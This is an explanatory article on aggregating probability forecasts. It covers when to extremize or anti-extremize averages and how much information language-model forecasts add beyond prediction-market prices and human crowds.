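The forecasts alone can't tell us whether to extremize their combination. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the combined probability is still 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it is 4/5.

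### Why averages are underconfident

In 2010 the statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is underconfident, meaning too close to the base rate. Suppose, for example, that half of all events occur, and that two forecasters each have separate evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Each therefore forecasts either 70% or 30% and is perfectly calibrated.

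| Forecasts | How often this occurs | Average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 70% | 29% | 70% | 84% |
| One 70%, one 30% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 30% | 29% | 30% | 16% |

A single forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.210 here. Averaging the two forecasts lowers it to 0.193, and doubling the log-odds of the average lowers it to 0.181.

Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extended the theorem to forecasts of quantities and explained it in terms of variance. A calibrated forecaster who knows more gives forecasts that vary more from question to question, because she more often has a reason to move away from the base rate. The best combined forecast must therefore vary at least as much as the most variable individual's forecasts. In the example, the standard deviation is 20 percentage points for each person's forecasts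 and 26 for the right combined answers, but only 15 for the averages. Satopää and Ungar add that medians also tend to reduce variance.

Real forecasters also make random errors. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) separates the effect of these errors from that of incomplete information.

Random errors matter because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the evidence supports 95%, an error can lower a forecast by up to 95 points but raise it by at most five. For example, three forecasters might say 81%, 95% and 99%. Their mean is 92%, but their median is 95%, and averaging their log-odds also gives 95%.

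A sensible forecaster with incomplete information stays closer to 50%, but the group as a whole has more information than she does. If ten people all say 60% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than any of them. Incomplete information affects the mean, the median and the mean of log-odds alike, so Baron and colleagues suggest comparing the mean with the median to distinguish its effect from that of random error. If the mean needs to be extremized much more than the median, random error is probably responsible for the difference.

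### How far to push

The simplest way to choose the size of the push is to fit it to past outcomes. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, did this with a rule that has one adjustable number, a:

log-odds of the combined forecast = a × average log-odds of the individual forecasts

A parameter value of 1 leaves the mean of the log-odds unchanged, and larger values extremize it. The rule is hard to overfit because it has only this one parameter to estimate, and it has been tested on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts. But we can't tell from a fitted value why a group needs extremizing, so it gives little guidance about a different group.

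Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar derive the factor from what the forecasters know. In their model, many small pieces of evidence count for or against an event, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees a share δ of all the evidence, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. For n forecasters, first calculate

γ = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

This is the same expression as the effective crowd size for forecasters with correlated errors. The extremizing factor is then

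γ × √((1 − δ) / (1 − γδ))

The factor applies to probits, a scale much like log-odds. If everyone has the same evidence, γ and the factor are both 1. If ten forecasters share half of their evidence, γ is 1.8. The square root raises the factor further when each forecaster knows a lot.

The forecasts on a single question are enough to estimate both δ and λ, without past outcomes. Forecasts far from 50% suggest the forecasters know a lot, and close agreement suggests they know the same things. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested this method on 123 events forecast by 44 of the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, and it had a better Brier score than three kinds of plain average. But only 23 of the events happened, so almost any method that lowered low forecasts had a good chance of improving the score.

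They also report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needed little or no extremizing. That fits the model, because teammates had shared what they knew, so each person's forecast already reflected most of the team's evidence.

### A factor for unknown overlap

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for an extremizing factor that is safe when nobody knows how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. They measured how much a combined forecast improves on the prior, which is the forecast everyone would make before seeing any evidence. They expressed this improvement as a share of what someone with all the forecasters' evidence could achieve, and looked for the rule that guarantees the largest share in the worst case.

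No rule for combining forecasts can guarantee an accurate result without some restriction on the evidence the forecasters have. Suppose two people each see one of two coin tosses, and the event happens if the coins land differently. Both will forecast 50%. Together they know the answer, but no formula can recover it from two forecasts of 50%.

Neyman and Roughgarden rule out such cases by assuming that evidence has diminishing returns. More exactly, they assume that if two groups of forecasters both learn one more person's evidence, each group predicts the other's forecast at least as well as before. The coin tosses break this condition. At first, a group with no evidence knows that the person who saw the first toss will say 50%. Once both learn the second toss, that person knows the answer and the group can't predict her forecast.

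Under this assumption, they recommend

combined forecast = prior + d × (average forecast − prior)

The factor d depends on the number of forecasters. The last three columns show the guaranteed share of the possible improvement.

| Forecasters | d | One forecaster at random | Plain average | Extremized average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
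| 10 | 1.62 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

As the number of forecasters grows, d approaches √3, or about 1.73. If two forecasters both say 70%, the rule gives 76%.

The best extremizing factor, d, depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. It is 1 when their evidence is identical, and it equals the number of forecasters for some kinds of independent evidence. When the overlap is unknown, a d between 1 and √3 limits the damage in both cases, but it isn't an estimate of how much evidence any real group shares. Someone who knows that ten forecasters read the same three articles should use a smaller d.

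The theorem also concerns quantities such as economic growth, and its rule adjusts the average forecast directly rather than its log-odds. If ten forecasters average 90% and the prior is 50%, the rule gives 115%, which must be capped at 100%. Applying the factor of √3 to log-odds keeps probabilities between 0% and 100%, but Neyman and Roughgarden's proof doesn't cover that version.

### Extremizing away from the base rate

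The guarantee depends on knowing the prior. If the prior is unknown and there are five forecasters, no rule can guarantee more than 0.36 of the possible improvement, which is barely better than the plain average. Many extremizing methods assume that the prior is 50%, which can move a forecast in the wrong direction.

Suppose that 27% of events of a certain kind happen, as in Turtel and colleagues' training questions, and that two forecasters both say 40%. In log-odds, the base rate is −0.99 and the average forecast is −0.41. The table compares two ways of applying a factor of √3.

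| Starting point | Calculation in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.73 × (−0.41) = −0.70 | 33% |
| Base rate of 27% | −0.99 + 1.73 × (−0.41 + 0.99) = 0.03 | 51% |

Both forecasters had reasons to think the event was more likely than usual. If they had the same reasons, the right answer is 40%, and if their reasons were independent, Bayes' rule gives 55%. A forecast of 51% lies between these, but 33% is worse than the plain average in both cases. Satopää and Ungar make the same point about a region where it rains on 20% of days. An average forecast of 30% for tomorrow should move up, even though it is closer to 0% than to 100%.

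Pushing forecasts away from 50% can still improve scores on a set of questions that mostly resolve no. It lowers every forecast that is already below 50%, which helps if the language models lean towards yes. A good result on such questions may therefore come from correcting that lean and have little to do with the forecasters' separate evidence.

The two corrections can conflict. Extremizing away from a base rate of 27% is the same as Platt scaling with a slope of √3 and a constant of +0.73, but correcting a lean towards yes requires a negative constant. Someone with enough resolved questions should fit the constant along with the slope, because a constant calculated from the base rate alone does not correct for the lean.

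The base rate of a set of questions is also only a rough estimate of the prior for any one of them. If everyone knows that a candidate leads by 20 points in the polls, forecasters start from something like a 95% chance that she wins, regardless of what share of election questions resolves yes.

### When to move a forecast back

Sometimes the average forecast is already too far from the prior and needs to be moved back toward it. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019) call this correction anti-extremizing. They attribute the need for it to evidence that the forecasters share but the person combining their forecasts hasn't seen.

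In one of their examples, two analysts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Knowing nothing about the default rate, both start at 50%, and each then studies the records of two past borrowers. Bayes' rule gives a forecast of (defaults + 1)/(borrowers + 2), so an analyst who saw two defaults forecasts 75%, and an analyst who saw one forecasts 50%.

| Forecasts | Average | Right answer if they studied four different borrowers | Right answer if one borrower was the same |
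|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 75% and 50% | 62.5% | 67% | 60% |

In the bottom row, the analysts who shared a borrower saw only three borrowers between them. The shared borrower must have defaulted, because the first analyst saw only defaults. So together they saw two defaults among three borrowers, which gives 60%. Both forecasts include the shared default, so the average gives it too much weight and is too high.

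The example also shows why extremizing is usually right when the forecasts share no evidence. Each forecast gives some weight to the starting point of 50%, so the average also counts that starting point twice. When shared evidence points away from the starting point, the evidence and the starting point push the average in opposite directions, and the right correction depends on which effect is larger.

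Lichtendahl and colleagues then fitted their rule to three statistical models' forecasts of defaults on about a million US home loans and defects in about 73,000 used cars. The rule extremized the average about 80% of the time and anti-extremized it otherwise. Its log penalty for the loans was 0.2327, compared with 0.2347 for the plain average and 0.2329 for a fitted logit model. The results for the cars were similar. Choosing whether to extremize or anti-extremize each forecast therefore improved very little on the simpler logit model.

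Miscalibrated forecasters are a more common reason to move a forecast back toward 50%. All the arguments for extremizing assume that individual forecasts are calibrated, but the mean of Douven's 15 models scored worse than a constant 50%. If a user multiplies every forecast's distance from 50% by the same factor, the Brier score is a U-shaped function of that factor. When a factor of 1, which leaves the forecasts unchanged, scores worse than a factor of 0, which sets them all to 50%, any factor above 1 would score even worse.

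### The correction in the AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on the AIA Forecaster's 498 questions. One was log-odds extremizing, which is the logit model with a fixed factor d:

log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) = (d/n) Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

This turns out to be Platt scaling under another name. Let g be the forecast whose log-odds equal the average of the individual log-odds:

log(g/(1 − g)) = (1/n) Σ log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

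Substituting this into the first equation gives

log(p̂/(1 − p̂)) = d × log(g/(1 − g))

which is Platt scaling of g with a slope of d and no constant. The two corrections in the test therefore differ only in how they pool the forecasts beforehand. If two runs say 60% and 80%, their mean is 70%, and Platt scaling with a slope of √3 turns it into 81%. The mean of their log-odds corresponds to 71%, and the same slope turns that into 83%.

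The table gives the Brier scores. The third column uses corrections fitted to every question in the same benchmark except the one being forecast. The last column uses corrections fitted to a separate set of questions that Danny Halawi and colleagues released in 2024.

| Correction | Factor fixed at √3 | Fitted on the benchmark | Fitted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of the mean | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
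| Log-odds extremizing | 0.1085 | | |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The uncorrected mean scored 0.1140. When Alur and colleagues fitted the corrections on data from outside the benchmark, isotonic regression lost most of its benefit and Platt scaling lost almost half. The fixed factor needed no fitting and did nearly as well as a slope learned from the benchmark itself. The choice of factor may have been lucky, since the theorem behind it concerns a different problem. The best slope in hindsight was 2.27, so a somewhat larger factor would have helped a little more.

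Most of the gain came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. Extremizing hardly moves forecasts near 50%, and the scores of those near 0% or 100% have little room to improve. Moving a 70% forecast to 81% improves the expected score if more than about 76% of such events happen, and worsens it if fewer do.

Alur and colleagues chose Platt scaling over log-odds extremizing partly because log-odds extremizing starts from a pool of forecasts, whereas Platt scaling can also correct the single forecast that the system's supervisor produces.

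They also applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' median forecasts, because comparing corrected machine forecasts with uncorrected human ones could be unfair. The superforecasters did best with a slope of 1.72, but the system, with a slope of √3, still scored slightly better.

### Do ten runs of one model have different evidence?

The AIA Forecaster's extremizing factor comes from a theorem about people who have different evidence. Alur and colleagues, however, say it works because it corrects hedging, the tendency of each run to stay too close to 50%. The same formula corrects for both, so we can't tell from the score which explanation is right. The answer affects how to use the factor elsewhere. If it corrects hedging, a single run needs it as much as an average of ten does, and a new model that hedges less will need a smaller factor. If it corrects for separate evidence, a single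 run doesn't need it, and the factor should grow as a user adds runs or mixes models.

One argument for hedging is that all ten runs use the same model, with the same training data and habits of reasoning, and will often find the same main articles. If they share almost all their evidence, the partial information model gives an extremizing factor near 1, far below √3.

One objection is that each run searches separately, and Alur and colleagues note that these searches can diverge a great deal. One run may find a court filing that the other nine miss, and private evidence of this kind justifies extremizing.

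The small disagreement between runs suggests that such evidence can't matter much. Runs with different evidence may happen to agree on any one question, like the two people who saw different flips land heads, but over hundreds of questions, important private evidence should often push their forecasts apart. Repeated forecasts of the same question have a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points.

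Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's model can turn this figure into an extremizing factor. If a single run's forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the full set of questions, then in the model each run has half of all the evidence. The figure then implies that the runs share about 95% of their evidence, which gives a factor of about 1.07 for ten runs. A factor of √3 would require them to share only about 70%, and their repeated forecasts would then have a standard deviation of about 16 points.

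The factor isn't very sensitive to the assumed spread. If a run's forecasts over all questions had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 29, the factor would still be only about 1.14. Some of the seven points must also come from random differences in reasoning, so even less can come from private evidence. Hedging reduces both the disagreement between runs and the differences between questions, and the estimate depends mainly on the ratio of the two.

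The system's best slope was 2.27, larger than the superforecasters' 1.72, even though the superforecasters should have needed more extremizing. They were separate people who worked mostly alone, so they should have had more private evidence than ten runs of one model. With 498 questions, each slope is uncertain by about 0.2, so the difference is only moderate evidence against that expectation. Some superforecasters may also have hedged because they were short of time, and a few leaked answers could have raised the system's slope.

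Baron and colleagues' other reason, random error at the ends of the scale, doesn't seem to explain the gain either. If such error had pulled the mean of the ten runs far towards 50%, the median should have scored clearly better than the mean. It scored only 0.0002 better, while the correction improved the score by 0.0064.

Hedging therefore looks like the main reason why extremizing helped the AIA Forecaster, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. A developer could do so in two steps with stored forecasts:

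1. Fit a slope and a constant to single runs, and use them to correct every run.
2. Average the corrected runs for each question, and fit a second slope to the averages.

If hedging is the only problem, the first slope should be well above 1 and the second close to 1. If the runs are calibrated but have different evidence, the first slope should be about 1 and the second much larger.

The developer should then repeat the test with runs that all read the same articles, and with runs of several different models. Runs that read the same articles still vary at random but have no private evidence from searches, so their second slope serves as a baseline. If separate searches matter, the second slope should be larger than this baseline for runs that search on their own.

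For calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a slope fitted to 500 independent questions has a standard error of about 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish a second slope of 1.07 from one of 1.73. Distinguishing 1.07 from 1 would take about 4,000 questions.

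## Models that have seen human forecasts, and how to combine the two

Extremizing makes sense only when forecasters have separate evidence, and a model that has read a human forecast may have none of its own. Models often see human forecasts. ForecastBench offers entrants the market price along with each market question, and a model that searches the web can find the odds in a news story. People can also consult a model before they forecast.

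### Copying a price, using it and adding to it

Suppose a prediction market gives a bill a 70% chance of passing. One model reads the price and answers 70%. Its Brier score will match the market's whether or not the bill passes, and anyone who can see the price learns nothing from the model's forecast. A second model would have forecast 40% on its own, but reads the price and answers 60%. Its forecast has probably improved, but only because of the market. A third model has found a committee vote that traders overlooked and answers 80%, so it is the only one of the three that adds information to the price.

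A Brier score doesn't distinguish between these models. Good Judgment quotes ForecastBench's managers as saying that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) examined the benchmark's results for July 2024. Of the 15 model versions with the best scores on market questions, 14 had seen the price. The best scored 0.100, but the price itself scored 0.069.

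Ranking models by how much they beat the market doesn't help either. If all the models answer the same questions, the market's score is the same for each of them, so subtracting it leaves their order unchanged.

A model can give a forecast close to the market price without copying it. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would give a similar answer.

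### What a model gains from seeing the price

Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster with and without the market price on 76 prediction-market questions from ForecastBench. They blocked the largest prediction-market websites, so the model could see the price only when they supplied it.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with price, no search | 0.103 |
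| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, no price | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model forecast better when it was given the market price, but still not as well as the price itself. With search, it beat the price even without being given it, which suggests that it had found information the price didn't reflect. But there were only 76 questions, and the events were already over, so leaked answers may have helped. In the trial on 64 live markets, where no outcome could leak, the system scored 0.1002 without the price, slightly better than the market's 0.1111. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show which is more accurate.

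The pattern for models without search also appears in a larger comparison. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price, and Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs. The typical difficulty-adjusted Brier score, converted back from the benchmark's index, was about 0.235 without the price and 0.102 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085.

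### Has anyone beaten the market?

In the test that Dominus ran, where none of the 527 forecasters significantly beat the market, 442 were significantly worse than it.

The test was harder than Dominus's description of it as a comparison with the price the forecasters saw. ForecastBench's adjusted score uses the market price on the day forecasts are due, ten days after the price in the prompt. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the later price scored 0.0767 and the earlier one 0.0843, so a forecaster had to improve on the price in the prompt by nearly 0.008 to tie. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that the later price is the right standard because entrants have tools. That's reasonable for a competition, but it means that an entrant could have improved on the price it saw and still failed the test.

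The correction for multiple tests also needs care, because 437 of the 527 forecasters were clearly worse than the market before any correction. That leaves 90 that might have been equally good. If all 90 were as good as the market, about two would look significantly better by luck. The two that did look significantly better were a May 2026 entry from Cassi, ahead by 0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median, ahead by 0.017 (p = 0.017).

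Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi's system for its high score on market questions, and most of the same forecasts went into the new test. So there is some evidence that the superforecasters beat even the later price, though it comes from only 57 questions.

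### Testing a mix

A forecaster can lose to the market and still know something that traders don't. To find out, a user can mix the two forecasts and see whether the mix beats both. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when this will happen. Write g for the existing forecast, f for the model's forecast and y for the outcome, and let the mix be

g + w(f − g)

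The weight with the best expected Brier score, and the improvement it brings over g, are

w = E[(f − g)(y − g)] / E[(f − g)²]

improvement = w² × E[(f − g)²]

The numerator of the first formula is positive when the model's forecast tends to be above the market price for events the market underrates and below it for events the market overrates. If the model copies the price, f − g is always zero and the choice of weight doesn't affect the combined forecast.

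For example, suppose a market gives 50% on every question in a set. A model gives 70% on half of them, which happen 55% of the time, and 30% on the other half, which happen 45% of the time. The market's expected Brier score is 0.25 and the model's is 0.27, which is worse. The model's forecasts are on the correct side of 50% for each half, but they are much too extreme. The best weighted average puts 0.25 on the model and 0.75 on the market, which gives forecasts of 55% and 45% and an expected score of 0.2475.

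With the best weight between 0 and 1, chosen in hindsight, the mix can never score worse than either source alone, so Alur and colleagues scored it on each question with a weight fitted to the other questions.

| Questions | Market | Model | Mix | Weight on the model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from busy markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |

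On the busy markets, the model was clearly less accurate than the price but still received a third of the weight, and the mix beat both. The formulas fit these results if the model and the market typically differed by about 21 percentage points, so this model was not copying the price. Two things could make the result look stronger than it is. The 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each used on five dates, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,610 separate markets would. And if the model found a leaked answer, in this test it would look like information that the market lacked.

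On the ForecastBench questions, mixing in the price made the forecast slightly worse, but the price may still have been useful. The model's score of 0.075 is the same as that of the version that had already been given the price. If Alur and colleagues used that version, the price was already part of the model's forecast.

### How much information models add

Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, measured how much information a model's forecast adds to the market price across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026. It fitted one formula that predicts outcomes from the market price alone and another that also uses the model's forecast, then compared their log scores. Because an extra input always improves the fit a little by chance, Vaticinus subtracted the improvement expected from a useless forecast.

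The models' forecasts improved the log score by only 0.0012 on average, equivalent to raising the probability of the actual outcome by about 0.1% (e.g. from 70% to 70.1%). Newer models added no more than older ones. For individual superforecasters, the average improvement was 0.091, or about 10%, but this comes from a single round of 56 questions.

Some of that human advantage may come from comparing the forecasts with an old market price. In this analysis the price scored 0.131 on the superforecasters' questions, while Dominus gives 0.100 for the due-date price on 57 questions from the same round. The scores probably differ because Vaticinus Research used the price from ten days earlier. If so, superforecasters who read the news during those ten days would get credit for things the market had also learned by the time forecasts were due. This can't easily explain the whole advantage, since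 the superforecasters also seem to have beaten the later price.

The models in the main analysis were ForecastBench's own baselines, which used standard prompts, some of which included news articles. Outside teams' systems, which did their own research, added more (0.0040), but the difference almost disappeared when their best round was excluded. The near-zero result is therefore good evidence about models that work from a prompt but much weaker evidence about systems like the AIA Forecaster.

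### Where a weaker model helps

Tiwari and colleagues had four open models forecast 4,974 resolved questions without search or access to existing forecasts. They compared the results with existing forecasts from markets, human crowds and statistical methods, which they had corrected for past miscalibration. The best model scored 0.0946, about 25% worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. A mix of model and existing forecasts, with weights learned from earlier questions, scored 0.0732, which was 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

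The benefit varied a good deal by source.

| Existing forecast | Brier score alone | Mixed with models |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| Crowd forecasts from ForecastBench | 0.0582 | 0.0552 |
| INFER, a forecasting crowd | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
| Statistical forecasts of data series | 0.1737 | 0.1691 |

The gain on Polymarket, where people trade for real money, was too small to distinguish from zero. Across markets and crowds, Tiwari and colleagues also found that the models' combined weight fell from 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least human participation to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. This makes sense if a large crowd has usually already taken account of the information behind a model's forecast. But participation wasn't assigned at random, so something else about popular questions could be responsible.

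The total gain is about 0.0025, a quarter of the usual gap between good forecasters. The models also made their forecasts after the events, so some outcomes may have been in their training data even though the questions came after their training cutoffs. On 1,173 later held-out questions, the gain was almost as large (0.0023), but its 95% interval ran from a loss of 0.0004 to a gain of 0.0049. A user with a small crowd or only a statistical forecast has more to gain from models like these than one with a busy market to consult, who can expect very little.

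### Showing a model the human forecast, or averaging

A user can easily combine a model's forecast with a human one by showing the model the human forecast and asking it to revise its own, or by averaging the two without showing the model the human forecast. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* compared these methods on its 31 Metaculus questions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each made a forecast, then read the human median and revised. The prompt warned that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong.

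| Model | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Average of first forecast and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* found that showing two models the human median improved their scores by 17% to 28%, but that averaging each model's original forecast with the median did better still. Both models responded sensibly, moving further when they had started further from the crowd, but they didn't move by the right amount. The difference between revising and averaging was statistically significant, but the test exaggerates the certainty because it treated three runs on the same question as independent. None of these comparisons shows that the models added anything to the crowd, which would require the average to beat the human median alone.

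Tiwari and colleagues' study suggests a further reason not to show models the existing forecast before they make their own. Showing it to them improved their own Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098, but the most that mixing in their forecasts could improve the existing forecast's score fell by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. The correlation between the two forecasts rose from 0.60 to 0.84. A developer who chose a prompt by the model's own score would include the existing forecast, which makes the model less useful to someone who already has the market price.

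The AIA Forecaster also scored better when it saw the price, at 0.075 compared with 0.085 without it. A fair comparison for the 0.075 is the score from combining the price with the forecast made without seeing it.

### People who consult a model

Language models also influence human forecasters. In the experiment in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, 991 participants forecast six quantities, such as the number of commercial flights in operation on a given day. One group had a superforecaster assistant, another had a noisy assistant instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group had a weaker model that was told not to make forecasts.

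Both forecasting assistants reduced people's errors compared with the control group, the biased one by 28% and the other by 24%. When asked directly, the biased assistant overestimated the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea in December 2023 by 471%, so people can't have gained by simply trusting it. Perhaps even a bad estimate helps someone who has no idea whether the answer is in the hundreds or the millions. If so, the benefit might not carry over to probabilities, which always lie between 0% and 100%.

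One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on the results. *AI-Augmented Predictions* also reports the results without that question. The errors below are in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

| Assistant | Average individual error | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting advice | 0.40 | 0.11 |
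| Biased advice | 0.47 | 0.28 |

With the biased assistant, individuals did better than those in the control group, but their median did worse than the control group's. This could easily happen if everyone hears the same bad advice, because a median doesn't remove errors that people share. But the evidence that the median did worse is thin. The researchers decided to drop the Bitcoin question after seeing the data, and with all six questions included, the biased assistant's group had the best median. It's also not entirely clear whether they scored each group's median forecast or took the median of its members' errors.

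Spiro looked for signs of the same influence on Metaculus. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after February 1, 2023. The crowd had moved towards language models' forecasts on those questions, with a correlation of 0.20, but crowds and models both tend to move towards the truth as news arrives. After Spiro controlled for the outcome, each percentage point of difference between the model's forecast and the crowd's earlier one was associated with a movement of only 0.023 points towards the model's forecast (p = 0.36).

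The 95% interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so even at the upper end, a crowd 20 points away from the model would have moved only about 1.5 points towards it. That rules out a large effect over those few months, but not a small one. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Spiro's figures imply that raising this chance to 80% would take about 1,300 questions, rather than the roughly 500 he suggests would be enough.

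More questions wouldn't solve every problem. Spiro used forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made in 2025, and forecasters in early 2023 could not have consulted those models. The later models may also know about news that moved the crowd at the time, so ChatGPT could appear to have influenced the crowd even if nobody had used it. Repeating the analysis with two dates before ChatGPT's launch, when its true influence must have been zero, would be a useful check. We can also infer little from the result about the present, when many forecasters use AI routinely.

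### When to count the two forecasts as separate evidence

The superforecasters on ForecastBench had also seen the market price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Combining that forecast with the price and then extremizing the result would count the traders' evidence twice. Similar double counting would occur if a model had read the price before forecasting, or if a trader had asked a model before trading.

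The safest procedure is to record the model's forecast before the model sees any human forecast, then combine the two using a weight fitted to past questions from the same source. The fitted weight accounts for evidence the forecasts share, so there is no need to assume they are independent. For a busy market, a sensible starting weight on the model's forecast is close to zero unless the model does its own research.

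A model can see human forecasts even when prediction-market sites are blocked, because news articles quote odds and polls, and its training data contain years of expert opinion. Traders may also consult the same model, which a user can't prevent. If they do, the market price will already reflect the model's information, and the model's forecast should get less weight when combined with the price, even if the model is improving. A weight fitted last year may therefore be too high, and users should refit it as new questions resolve.
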